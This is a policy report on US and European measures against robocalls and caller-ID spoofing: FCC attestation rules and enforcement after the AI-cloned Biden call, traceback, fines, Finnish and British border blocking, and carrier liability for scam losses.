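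Showing the attestation to the person answering could do harm, because a tick beside the number might suggest that the caller is honest when the carrier has vouched only for the number. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers that pass an A-level attestation on to a customer's phone to also send the caller's verified name. This would give the customer more useful information, but it would make improper attestations more dangerous if carriers verified names as carelessly as some now verify numbers.

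### What would the May 2026 proposals change?

Trusty (2026), one of the commissioners who approved the FCC's May 2026 proposals, said in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that after roughly five years of deployment, carriers had at times followed the signing standards inconsistently and the results were uneven. The FCC adopted the proposals on May 20 as a request for comments, allowing 30 days after official publication for comments and 60 for replies. They don't bind carriers unless the FCC adopts final rules.

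The FCC's rules now require carriers to follow the A, B and C attestation levels only as part of the industry standard. The FCC would write the levels into the rules themselves. It would define an improper attestation as one that breaks the standard or the FCC's rules, including one that conflicts with what the carrier knows, or should know, about the call. The rules would bar carriers from deliberately setting an attestation too high or too low, and from selling better attestations, for example by telling a customer to buy another service to get an A.

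One proposal would address the invalid numbers that TNS found by barring carriers from giving an A to a call from an invalid or unassigned number. Software can check this automatically, so carriers should be able to comply at little cost, and violations should be easy to prove. The rule would not stop scammers who display a bank's working number.

Two hardship exemptions from call signing remain, one for carriers that can't get a permit to sign and one for small carriers whose calls start on satellite links. In December 2025 FCC staff kept both but suggested that the first might no longer be necessary, and the FCC now believes that at least one of them may not be needed. Ending the permit exemption would probably have little effect on signing coverage, since so few carriers claim it.

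A proposed ban on accepting unsigned internet calls would matter more. If one carrier fails to sign a call and the next fails to correct this, later carriers may still accept it. The ban would require them to refuse it. The FCC also wants to extend the duty to sign unsigned calls beyond the first intermediate carrier. The share of signed calls could then rise quickly, perhaps to nearly 100%. But intermediate carriers could properly give these calls only a C-level attestation, so terminating carriers might learn little more about who was calling.

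The FCC also asked whether tighter rules would make attestations reliable enough for it to ban carriers from blocking A calls or labelling them as spam. Legitimate businesses would welcome such a ban, because they complain that analytics programs wrongly flag their calls. But in the August figures, 39% of the robocalls with a known attestation had an A. Stricter checks would remove some of these, but under a ban carriers would have to let the rest through, including scammers' calls from rented numbers.

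## What has enforcement against robocallers and their carriers achieved?

American investigators trace illegal calls much faster than they used to, and the FCC has stopped some large robocall campaigns by making other carriers refuse the calls. Fines have achieved far less, because the FCC can't collect them itself and robocallers seldom pay. Cutting a carrier off from the network also has limited effect, because the carrier is easy to replace. The fake Biden message of January 2024 is a good test of enforcement because investigators found both the caller and the carrier.

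### What happened after the fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Swenson reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that the call suggested they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. The calls displayed someone else's number, but Lingo Telecom gave them an A attestation.

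The FCC, New Hampshire's attorney general and telecoms trade groups traced the calls to Lingo and identified the suspected caller, according to *FCC* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The FCC acted quickly for a regulator, but the primary was already two weeks past when it told Lingo on February 6 to stop carrying the traffic. It also told other carriers that they could lawfully block Lingo's calls if the company didn't deal with the problem within 48 hours.

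The cloned voice hardly mattered to the legal case. Cooley explains that the false number was enough to make the calls illegal, so the FCC didn't have to decide whether the law also prohibited artificial voices in political calls. A human mimic who used the same false number could have faced the same fine.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department nine weeks later. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The acquittal didn't cancel the fine, because the federal case concerned the phone number the calls displayed rather than voter suppression. Swenson reports that Kramer also faced civil damages.

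The FCC had more success with the carrier, Lingo. It proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo for breaking the signing rules, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, seven months after the calls. Lingo's business depended on other carriers accepting its traffic, which gave the FCC leverage that it never had over Kramer.

### When is an AI voice illegal?

Two days after the letter to Lingo, the FCC announced a ruling that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by AI. Callers may still use an AI voice if the person called has consented or an exemption applies, although news reports called the ruling a ban. The act also requires a message in an artificial voice to identify the caller at the start.

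Fortune (2024) reported that people who receive these illegal calls can sue for up to $1,500 per call. Such lawsuits are a threat to an American company or a consultant like Kramer, but they mean little to a scam centre abroad, which is already committing fraud and whose victims don't know whom to sue. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated, a rule only honest callers would follow.

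The ruling now has less authority in court than it did in 2024. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who wants to overturn an FCC order must petition an appeals court within 60 days. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that this does not require trial courts to accept the FCC's reading of the telephone consumer law in private lawsuits, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Judges should respect the FCC's view but must interpret the law themselves.

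This probably changes little for a recorded clone, since a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The outcome is less certain for live voice conversion, because a defendant could argue that a person is speaking and the software only alters the sound. The FCC's ruling alone would not settle that argument.

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the request covers only noncommercial political calls. Callers would have to offer an opt-out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days.

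Club for Growth argues that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling. It also points out that the law already allows unsolicited automated calls to landlines. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Swenson that the waiver could weaken a major deterrent.

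Harper's objection has some merit. The waiver wouldn't have legalised the fake Biden call, because it used a false number. But in 2020 two political hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to majority-Black areas falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them $5.1 million under the telephone consumer law, the law the petition would relax. If similar callers kept to the petition's limits, the FCC could no longer fine them for failing to get consent, and prosecutors would have to rely on laws against deceiving or intimidating voters.

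The FCC could have ruled before the November midterm elections. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the petition as pending on October 20, two weeks before the vote.

### The fines that nobody collects

The FCC imposed only one fine for illegal robocalls or spoofing in 2024, the one against Kramer. It told Congress that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money that year for violations of the two main laws against these practices. Lingo's settlement is not included because that case was about the separate signing rules.

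Collection was already poor in 2019, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

Since 2018 the FCC has referred ten unpaid fines, totaling roughly $910 million, to the Justice Department. The largest, about $300 million, is against Sumco Panama and associated companies for calls selling car warranties. Two Texas telemarketers, John Spiller and Jakob Mears, owe $225 million, and Adrian Abramovich, who ran a holiday-sales operation in Florida, owes $120 million. The fines reflect the number of calls more than anyone's ability to pay, so even a determined collector would recover only a fraction.

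The Justice Department can also no longer start new suits to collect six of the ten fines, because it has five years from the date of a fine to sue and those six date from 2018 to 2021. The FCC caused some of the delay. It fined Kenneth Moser, a telemarketer, in 2020 but didn't refer the case until March 2023, and it took about two years to refer Spiller and Mears.

The TRACED Act of 2019 made it easier for the FCC to fine robocallers. The FCC no longer has to warn a robocaller before proposing a fine, and it has four years instead of one to act against intentional violations. But the Justice Department still has to collect the fines.

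### What the Supreme Court decided about FCC fines

For a time it looked as if the FCC might lose the power to fine companies. In a 2024 case, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings, because the Seventh Amendment entitles defendants in such cases to a jury. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint made the same argument against FCC fines totalling about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others upheld the fines against the other companies.

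On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the FCC could keep issuing fines because they aren't binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A company pays only if it chooses to or if the Justice Department wins a jury trial, in which the FCC's findings of fact carry no weight. Until then, the company owes no interest and faces no penalty for ignoring the fine, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

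The Court therefore let the FCC keep its power to issue fines because it found that power to be weak. The Congressional Research Service thinks that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, which the Justice Department might decide not to bring. A big carrier still has reasons to settle, since a trial is expensive and few companies want to defy their main regulator. Those reasons don't apply to a robocaller with a rented server, who now knows that ignoring the fine carries no legal penalty in itself.

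The judgment also makes the FCC's other powers more important. The FCC does not need the Justice Department or a jury to order other carriers to stop accepting a company's calls, and such an order ends the company's business even if the company has no money.

### How investigators trace a call

Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every carrier on a call's route. Now the Industry Traceback Group questions each carrier through a secure online portal. The group opens a trace if a credible source reports a call and its staff judge the call fraudulent, abusive or unlawful. Reports come from carriers, law enforcement, companies whose names scammers have used, and call-blocking firms such as YouMail, whose customers flag suspicious voicemails.

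Since January 2024, FCC rules have given each carrier 24 hours to answer a traceback request. Traces average 4.9 hops, so one could still take most of a week if every carrier took the full 24 hours.

The group opened 5,014 traces in 2024, counting both robocalls and live calls. YouMail's estimates imply that Americans receive more than 50 billion robocalls a year, many of them lawful, so there is roughly one trace for every ten million robocalls. Tracing one robocall can still expose the source of millions of identical ones. But when a live scammer calls a few chosen families a day, with or without a cloned voice, a trace may uncover only a handful of calls, and someone has to report one of them first.

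In 69% of completed traces in 2024, the originating carrier warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. This measure counts a warning the same as a cancelled account, so it overstates how firmly carriers acted. The FCC gives no reason for the fall, which might reflect the shift towards live calls, where a carrier has less evidence against its customer, or the arrival of less cooperative carriers.

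Call traces in 2024 involved 714 carriers, of which 275 had never appeared in a trace before, compared with 270 new carriers in 2023. Some of the new carriers may be honest companies that unknowingly carried a bad call. But if the supply of bad carriers were steadily running out, the number of new ones should fall each year.

The law requires the FCC to publish the names of carriers that refuse to take part in tracing, along with any reasons they give. Publication puts some pressure on companies that care about their reputation, but it won't identify a carrier that responds promptly with false information.

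### Cutting off a carrier's calls

When a trace leads to a carrier, the FCC can send it a formal notice of suspected illegal traffic. The carrier must investigate and report what it has done. If it doesn't answer properly, or keeps carrying similar calls, the FCC can issue an initial order that gives it a last chance to comply. A final order then requires every other carrier that takes calls directly from that carrier to stop doing so, starting 30 days later.

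This procedure can be slow. On April 4, 2024, the FCC wrote to Veriwave Telco about recorded calls offering help from a seemingly made-up "National Tax Relief Program." The campaign had grown in the three months before the tax filing season opened in January. Veriwave didn't reply, and the FCC issued its initial order on July 8. Even if a final order had followed the same day, other carriers could have kept accepting Veriwave's calls until August.

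Enforcement can also work very well. In July 2022 the FCC told American carriers to stop carrying calls from the network behind the car-warranty campaign, and it later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. No fine has had a comparable effect. But the campaign was an unusually easy target because it used the same sales pitch billions of times and sent its calls through a known group of companies. Estimates of all robocalls showed no similar fall, so other campaigns presumably made up much of the difference.

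Robocallers can replace a lost carrier cheaply. The FCC says wholesale calls to American mobiles cost less than a penny a minute, and many carriers bill in six-second steps, so a call the victim hangs up on costs almost nothing. The internet calling firms that compete for this traffic are often tiny. David Frankel, chief executive of ZipDX, told a Senate committee in 2019 that some consisted of "a few dozen people or perhaps just one or two."

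ZipDX claims that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. The claim should be read with caution, because Frankel has long argued for holding carriers responsible and the calls ZipDX collected may not represent the whole country. But if the figure is even roughly right, the FCC could do more by acting quickly against a few dozen companies than by checking thousands of forms.

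### Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC's enforcement has mostly consisted of checking companies' filings. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database or explain why it shouldn't remove them. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200. Other carriers must not accept calls directly from a removed company, so this was nominally the largest expulsion of carriers in American robocall enforcement.

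The effect of these removals on fraud is much harder to judge. The FCC removed the companies from its register because of faulty paperwork, and some had probably stopped trading or carried hardly any calls. A carrier that made its money from scam traffic had a strong incentive to correct its form and stay. The removals did show that the FCC could act against many companies at once without months of correspondence with each, and a cleaner register makes it easier to find out who runs a suspicious carrier.

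The register soon filled up again, with over 11,000 filings by July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Most of the new filers may be legitimate, but the FCC wrote that its rules must stay ahead of "bad actors' ability to enter (or re-enter)" the database. An owner whose filing is removed can set up another company, and a register of company names won't necessarily show that the same person owns both.

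The FCC adopted some improvements in December 2024. Carriers must now pay a filing fee, confirm their details every year and report changes promptly, and the FCC can impose higher fines for false information. In July 2026 it proposed screening new filers, auditing existing ones and keeping removed companies out, but it has not yet adopted these measures. The last is the most important, because removing a company achieves little if its owner can return under a new name.

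A removed carrier should also lose its ability to sign calls, since a signing permit requires a filing. Withdrawing only the permit is a weaker penalty, because the carrier can still send calls unsigned, through older equipment, or even with a revoked certificate.

### Taking carriers to court

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for the FCC or the Justice Department. In May 2023, 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, an Arizona internet calling firm, along with its owner and a vice-president. They alleged that the company had carried billions of illegal calls, including over 7.5 billion to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, and that the Industry Traceback Group had notified it of suspicious traffic at least 329 times.

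Those are allegations. A carrier that receives one trace request can plausibly blame a bad customer, but after hundreds that excuse is much weaker, and the traceback records become evidence that the carrier knew what it was carrying. Suing the people who run the company also makes it harder for them to escape by closing it and opening another. But a lawsuit of this size takes years, and scammers can find other carriers in the meantime.

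The FCC's case against SK Teleco concerned robocalls from callers posing as Walmart. Like the tax-relief calls, these robocalls were far easier to recognise and trace than a single call in a grandson's cloned voice.

### Which of the 2026 measures are in force?

Most of what the FCC announced in 2026 about vetting customers, carriers and phone numbers is not yet binding. The table separates existing duties from proposals.

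| Subject | Existing rule | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | An originating carrier must know its customers and take effective measures to stop them making illegal calls | Carriers would collect, verify, keep and recheck specified information about customers (April) |
| Upstream carriers | A carrier must take reasonable and effective steps to avoid companies that send it a high volume of illegal traffic | Carriers would verify details of those companies, monitor their traffic and refuse likely sources of illegal calls (May) |
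| Robocall Mitigation Database | Carriers must file, and may not take calls directly from a company without a filing | The FCC would screen filers more closely and try to keep removed companies out (July) |
| Phone numbers | Internet calling firms that get numbers directly from the national administrator must meet common anti-robocall conditions | The conditions would extend to other carriers and to resellers (March) |

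The existing rules on customers and upstream carriers set goals for companies but don't specify how to meet them. A carrier can therefore adapt its checks to its business, but a careless one can also claim that its checks were reasonable. A list of required documents would make violations easier to prove.

The upstream rule has another weakness against voice-cloning fraud: it applies to a "high volume" of illegal traffic, which a gang that rings a few grandparents a day may never produce. The customer rule has no such threshold, so the originating carrier's checks matter more for targeted fraud.

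The rules on phone numbers are further along. The FCC adopted the common conditions for internet calling firms in December 2025 and gave existing holders 30 days from the effective date to file the required information. PolicyRisk's *FCC Hands VoIP Providers Tools to Stomp Out Robocalls* (2026) gives the effective date as March 19, 2026, though some parts take effect later.

Those conditions do not cover companies that buy their numbers from someone else. When the FCC (2026) announced its March proposal, it said that most of its robocall investigations had involved resold numbers. Some resellers supply numbers for "cycling", in which a robocaller uses each number briefly, sometimes for a single call, and then discards it. Every call can come from a genuine number, and the robocaller stops using that number before call analytics software can identify it as bad. The proposal would address this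 directly by extending the conditions to resellers, if the FCC adopts it and checks what resellers certify.

On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, Mack reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026) adds that the decision restricts providers that use equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC presented the vote as a measure against both robocalls and espionage, but espionage seems the stronger reason. The carriers in the FCC's robocall cases have mostly been small internet calling firms, and a ban on three Chinese companies would not cover an American reseller that supplied numbers to a scam centre.

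## Does blocking spoofed calls at the border work better than signing them?

Border blocking is better than signing at stopping calls from abroad that display a false domestic number. Finland has almost eliminated such calls, and reported losses to one scam that relied on them fell from millions of euros a year to almost nothing. But a border check can't stop a scammer who displays a genuine foreign number, rents a domestic one or switches to a messaging app, and total fraud losses in Finland have kept rising.

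### What the gateway carrier does

A landline in Helsinki can't make a call from India. If a call from abroad displays that landline's number, either the caller has spoofed the number or its owner has let someone abroad use it. The gateway carrier can therefore judge the call by the number and the direction it came from, without a certificate or any help from the foreign carrier.

Traficom, Finland's communications regulator, recommended prohibiting the use of Finnish numbers as caller ID abroad. Carriers could then treat any such call as spoofed. Britain kept a short list of exceptions, which lets a company's overseas call centre keep showing the company's UK number.

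A carrier that finds a false number can either reject the call or let it through with the number hidden. The table compares these rules with those of two countries that chose signing. Its sources are the regulators' documents and *Adoption of Caller ID Authentication Technology and Other Techniques to Combat Robocalls*, a 2022 report by NANC, a council that advises the FCC.

| Country | Rule | In force |
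|---|---|---|
| Germany | Hide German numbers on calls from abroad, except mobile numbers | December 2021 |
| Finland | Block false landline numbers, and later false mobile numbers | July 2022 and October 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Block false landline numbers, and later hide unverified mobile numbers | May 2023, extended January 2025; mobiles from July 2027 |
| Canada | Sign calls on internet-based networks | November 2021 |
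| France | Sign calls | Mid-2023 |

### How can a carrier tell whether a mobile is abroad?

Mobile numbers are harder to screen because people travel. A British tourist who rings home from Kenya also makes a call from abroad with a UK number, and a carrier that blocked it would cut off a genuine caller.

How hard it is to fake a tourist's number depends largely on the network the tourist is using. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a decision by the British communications regulator, explains that calls home from 4G and 5G phones go first to the caller's own mobile company in the UK, which is called home routing. That company checks the number as a normal part of connecting the call, so the number is difficult for scammers to fake. On older 2G and 3G networks, the foreign carrier may instead pass the call to intermediate carriers, and it can then enter the UK through a gateway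 with no link to the caller's mobile company.

The gateway could check with the mobile company whether its customer is roaming, meaning connected to a foreign network. Carriers in Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia do this in real time. In the UK the check might have to go through several companies, because customers can keep their numbers when they switch provider. A central database would be quicker, but it would contain a live list of everyone abroad.

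Finland had a similar privacy problem. Regulations prevented carriers from telling one another where their customers were, according to *Scam calls damage trust in Finnish phone numbers*, a page by Elisa, the country's leading carrier. Finnish carriers now check mobile numbers through a shared system based on Elisa's design, and each pays a monthly fee for it.

A simple roaming check still leaves a gap, because it shows that a phone is abroad but not that the phone is making the call. A scammer who spoofed numbers at random would rarely pick a traveller's, but one who had seen a grandson's holiday photographs could deliberately spoof his number. Home routing doesn't have this weakness, because the call has to pass through the grandson's mobile company.

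### What happened in Finland

Finns lost €7.1 million in 2020 and 2021 to callers who posed as technical support staff, according to police estimates in Traficom's *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023). Elisa, which has about 40% of the market, found in July 2021 that roughly three-quarters of calls from abroad displayed a false number. It began blocking the spoofed calls that year, before any rule required it to.

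Traficom puts losses to technical support calls in 2022 at €600. *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, Elisa and Traficom's application for a European crime prevention award, puts them at under €3,000. Either way, losses fell by more than 99.9% from the average of the previous two years.

The national rule doesn't quite explain the timing of this remarkable fall. It took effect halfway through 2022, so a total of €600 for the whole year means the scam had almost stopped months earlier. Elisa's own blocking is the most likely cause. The TelecomDrive trade article *Call blocking solution from Elisa reveals phone scammers’ playbook* reports Elisa's account that scammers kept trying for a couple of weeks in 2021 before they gave up.

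But most Finns used other carriers. Perhaps those carriers also started blocking early, or the gangs abandoned the whole country once so many of their calls failed. The gangs may also have left for unrelated reasons. Elisa sells its system to other countries, so it has an interest in taking the credit.

Some scammers turned to mobile numbers, which the 2022 rule didn't cover. Traficom says spoofing of Finnish mobile numbers became even more common in the summer of 2023. A rule for mobile numbers took effect that October. In its first two weeks, carriers blocked more than 200,000 calls on some days, and about 60% of the calls from abroad that displayed a Finnish mobile number were fake.

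The *Weekly review* (2025) from Finland's national cyber security centre (NCSC-FI) reports that as many as 90% of calls from abroad once had false caller ID, and that scam calls then fell to about 10% and later to 3%. The 90% figure is for the worst days, so the usual level was lower, but the fall is still very large.

The award application estimates that blocking has kept tens of millions of euros from criminals. At the 2020–21 rate, Finns would have lost only about €14 million over the next four years. The estimate can therefore be right only if losses would have grown quickly or many victims never went to the police.

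### Why Ofcom decided against signing

Ofcom first received the opposite advice from *Issues in Calling Line Identification (CLI) Authentication in the United Kingdom* (Shockey, 2021), a consultant's report which argued that Britain should adopt STIR/SHAKEN and make it compulsory for every carrier, because the system wouldn't work otherwise. In April 2023 Ofcom asked for views on a fairly strict version, in which carriers would not by default connect a call showing a UK number unless the originating carrier had vouched for it.

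Consumer groups generally liked the idea, but phone companies doubted it would work. In February 2024 Ofcom decided not to go ahead for the time being, and gave three main reasons in its *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024).

British rules don't bind foreign carriers, so a British gateway would have to add its own statement to unsigned calls from abroad, much like an American C attestation. TalkTalk, a British phone company, objected that this would show which company let the call in but not whether the number was valid. BT added that any enforcement would come only after the scammer had reached the victim.

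Ofcom's second reason was that signing would not solve the roaming problem, so Britain would need a separate check for mobile numbers anyway. It also concluded that signing would be complex, slow and expensive, and that other measures could probably reduce spoofing sooner.

Two of these reasons also count against blocking. A gateway that blocks false UK numbers still can't verify a foreign number, and it still needs a roaming check. The main difference is that blocking stops a call from abroad that displays a British landline number, while a gateway signature only labels it.

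Signing would have had advantages for calls that start inside Britain, which border checks don't cover. Ofcom accepted that signing could make tracing much faster, which matters because some British carriers keep call records for only a few days. TalkTalk and others argued that a separate traceback system would be cheaper. They had an interest in avoiding the cost of signing, but American results since then have mostly supported their doubts about it.

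### What Britain has required instead

British carriers attach two numbers to each call. The Network Number tells other carriers where the call came from, and the Presentation Number appears on the recipient's phone. They are usually the same, but a caller can make them differ. In guidance that took effect in May 2023, Ofcom (2022) told carriers to block calls from abroad with a false UK Network Number. A scammer could get round this by faking only the Presentation Number, so Ofcom extended the blocking to that number from January 2025. According to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls*, every company and group that responded to the proposal supported it except the mobile operator Three.

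Some carriers had started blocking earlier. BT said it stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month, and calls to TalkTalk's customer contact centres fell by about 60%. TalkTalk's figure is more informative because it reflects what customers experienced, but it doesn't measure fraud.

UK Finance, the banking industry's association, records losses to fraud in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. Two Ofcom documents give the totals as £485 million in 2022 and £576 million in 2025. Scams that began with a call or text accounted for an estimated 44% of the 2022 total and 28% of the 2025 total, so losses to them fell from about £213 million to about £161 million while total losses rose.

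This is encouraging, but it can't all be attributed to blocking. The figures include texts, and carriers were also refusing calls that displayed numbers banks and public bodies never call from. Criminals may also have moved online for reasons unrelated to the phone network.

Criminals could still spoof UK mobile numbers from abroad. Ofcom collected data from the mobile operators in early 2026 and found that about six times as many calls arrived from abroad with UK mobile numbers as the operators knew to be genuine. Individual operators' estimates ranged from four to thirteen times. Some of the extra calls are legitimate, such as those from internet services that give customers a mobile number without a SIM card. But Ofcom thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of spoofed calls this way each year.

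From July 15, 2027, the first British carrier to receive such a call must mark the number as withheld unless the call came by a route that verifies it. Ofcom rejected outright blocking because it might cut off genuine travellers. It also rejected live roaming checks because fewer and fewer travellers' calls will need them. The consumer organisation Which? complained that Ofcom had never estimated the cost of blocking. Ofcom also dropped a plan to restore the numbers of genuine travellers on older networks after BT and VodafoneThree objected to the expense.

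Hiding the number may only modestly reduce how many people answer. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of people said they would probably answer a call from an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unfamiliar foreign one. If people behave as they say, a scammer with a withheld number would lose less than a third of the people who would have answered a call from a UK mobile number.

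The change should matter more when the scammer has cloned a voice. Until it takes effect, a scammer abroad who knows a grandson's mobile number may be able to display it, and the grandmother's phone will then show her grandson's name from her contacts. Afterwards, she would hear a familiar voice from a withheld number. The scammer could still plausibly claim to be ringing from abroad, because some genuine travellers' numbers will also be withheld.

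### Signing in Canada and France

Canada made signing a condition of providing phone service over internet-based networks. NANC reported in 2022 that carriers had deployed signing widely and that the American and Canadian governance bodies had begun discussing how to recognise each other's signatures.

France passed its law in July 2020 and gave carriers three years to authenticate caller ID. An industry working group chose STIR/SHAKEN, partly because it was already on the market and the schedule was tight. Ofcom noted in 2024 that the deadline had passed and that, according to media reports, the authorities were not yet enforcing it. These records cover deadlines and deployment, not fraud prevented, so they can't show whether signing worked better in Canada or France than in the United States.

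Ireland considered the same choice and ruled out signing in June 2023 because it needs internet-based networks throughout. The Irish regulator said it might reconsider if other measures failed. Spoofing was common there. In a July 2021 poll that NANC cites, 75% of Irish adults said they had received a scam call from an Irish number in the previous month. Elisa and Traficom say that Ireland has since applied the Finnish lessons.

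### Where did the scammers go?

Counts of blocked calls are a poor guide to fraud. Elisa has blocked over 23 million scam calls, according to Elisa and Traficom, but most of those calls would never have cost anyone money. A falling count does not necessarily mean less fraud, either. BT blocked gradually fewer calls after July 2022, but it strongly suspected that some scammers had switched to mobile numbers.

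Many scammers targeting people in Finland have switched to foreign numbers. NCSC-FI's *Weekly review* (2025) described a summer rise in calls from people posing as banks and authorities, often using foreign numbers and rarely Finnish ones. NCSC-FI's *Weekly review* (2026) reported recorded messages about a suspicious login, which told people to press a key to reach the bank's "security department". Traficom had warned in 2023 that scammers might use country codes beginning with +29, which resemble the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities.

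Foreign numbers are less useful to scammers if Finns are as reluctant to answer them as British people report being, but such numbers evidently still work well enough for some bank scams. Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to 148 million* reports that criminals kept €72.5 million from digital fraud in 2025, up from €62.9 million in 2024. In "safe account" scams, a caller posing as a bank employee typically persuades the victim to move money that is supposedly in danger. These scams involved €38.4 million, of which the banks blocked or recovered €23.8 million.

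The remaining €14.6 million is about four times what Finns lost each year to technical support calls before the blocking began. The comparison is rough because banks record more fraud than the police do. Losses might also have been higher if the callers could have displayed the bank's number. But stopping one form of phone fraud didn't stop phone fraud in general. Losses on a broader count, which includes the misuse of payment cards, passed €100 million in 2024, according to FIN-FSA's *Combating payment fraud requires action also outside the banking sector* (2025), a letter from Finland's financial supervisor to the European Commission.

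Other scammers leave the phone network. The City of Oulu's *Beware of scam calls made in the name of the police* (2026) passes on a Finnish police warning about scams aimed at foreign residents, and advises them to block unknown contacts on Google Meet, a video-calling service. In Japan, according to Altwlkany and colleagues, fraudsters typically contact victims by international phone call and then move them to a video chat on the messaging app Line, which no gateway carrier handles. International calls made up about 70% of fraud calls there in 2024 and 80% in the first half of 2025.

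Calls made through SIM boxes and rented numbers also avoid the border check, because they enter the network as domestic calls. Ofcom acknowledges that its new rule won't stop scammers who use genuine UK SIM cards this way, and that people may trust UK mobile numbers too much once spoofed ones disappear.

This displacement still has some value. Traficom points out that carriers and the authorities can act much more effectively against a real Finnish subscription than against a call from abroad. Local police can also seize the equipment. An Interpol operation in 2024 led to 40 arrests in South Africa and the seizure of more than 1,000 SIM cards. Banning possession of SIM boxes without a legitimate purpose would let police act before they could prove a particular fraud, but it would not affect numbers that scammers rent over the internet.

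### Would border blocking work in the United States?

Part of the method would transfer easily to the United States. American gateway carriers already have to identify unsigned foreign calls that display US numbers, because they must sign them. They could instead reject the calls that display landline numbers. For mobile numbers, gateways would need to check whether the phone is roaming. Even if hundreds of gateways sent queries, they would mainly go to the few companies that run the national mobile networks.

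Getting every gateway to take part would be harder. Finland's carriers sent specialists to joint workshops, and the award application credits their small, informal team for much of the success. The US Robocall Mitigation Database lists more than 10,000 companies, and one careless gateway carrier would be enough to leave a route open for spoofed calls. Ofcom rejected live checks partly because Britain doesn't license its gateway carriers and so has incomplete information about who they are.

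The United States also shares its country code, +1, with Canada and much of the Caribbean, including the Dominican Republic, so a gateway would have to distinguish American area codes from foreign ones. Britain has a smaller version of this problem with Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which use British numbers but are outside Ofcom's control.

Above all, many foreign scammers' calls don't come through a gateway. Between October 2021 and February 2022, callers abroad made almost 56% of the suspected illegal robocalls that the Industry Traceback Group traced, according to NANC. Yet almost 60% of the traces led to an originating carrier in the United States. If both percentages describe the same traces, they overlap by at least about 16 percentage points, which means that at least two in seven of the traced calls from foreign callers started with an American carrier. A border check would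 have missed those calls. The proportion is probably higher now, because far fewer traces end abroad.

Altwlkany and colleagues compared robocalls in 65 countries, found the threat significantly more severe in the United States, and judged signing ineffective there. But the United States adopted signing because it already had a severe robocall problem, so the comparison can't show that another policy would have worked better.

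A border ban would need an exception for foreign call centres. An American bank with staff in Manila could keep its calls working by sending them over the internet to a carrier in the United States, which would check the bank's right to the number before putting the calls onto the network. A scam centre could try to buy the same service from a less careful carrier, so the defence would depend on how well carriers checked their customers.

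## What happens when carriers must pay for scam losses?

A carrier that checks its customers carefully pays for the checks and may lose some business, while most of the benefit goes to people it has never dealt with. Making carriers pay for scam losses would give them a direct reason to check. Few countries have tried it, and it is too early to tell whether it reduces fraud. Singapore's mobile operators can be liable for losses from scam texts, but not from calls that use a cloned voice. Australia's carriers could eventually be liable for losses from either, but most of their duties don't start until March 2027.

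### What is a scam call worth to the carrier?

Illegal foreign calls now cost the carrier almost nothing. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), a set of proposals mostly about customer service call centres, the FCC asked how to make such calls expensive enough to deter them.

Suppose a carrier makes a profit of a tenth of a cent on each call, and a new customer offers it a million calls, for a total profit of $1,000. Suppose also that one call in 100,000 leads to someone sending the scammer $1,500, the median loss to scam calls in the FTC figures cited by the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The ten victims lose $15,000 in total, or 1.5 cents per call. That is 15 times what the carrier earns, but the carrier bears none of the loss, so it makes money by accepting the calls.

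If victims could claim from the carrier, it would do better to refuse a call whenever

*p* × *L* × *s* > *m*

where *p* is the chance that the call leads to a loss, *L* the size of the loss, *s* the share of such losses that the carrier ends up paying, and *m* its profit on the call. In this example, the carrier would lose money on the million calls once it had to cover just 7% of the victims' losses. Most victims could fail to claim, and the traffic would still not be worth having.

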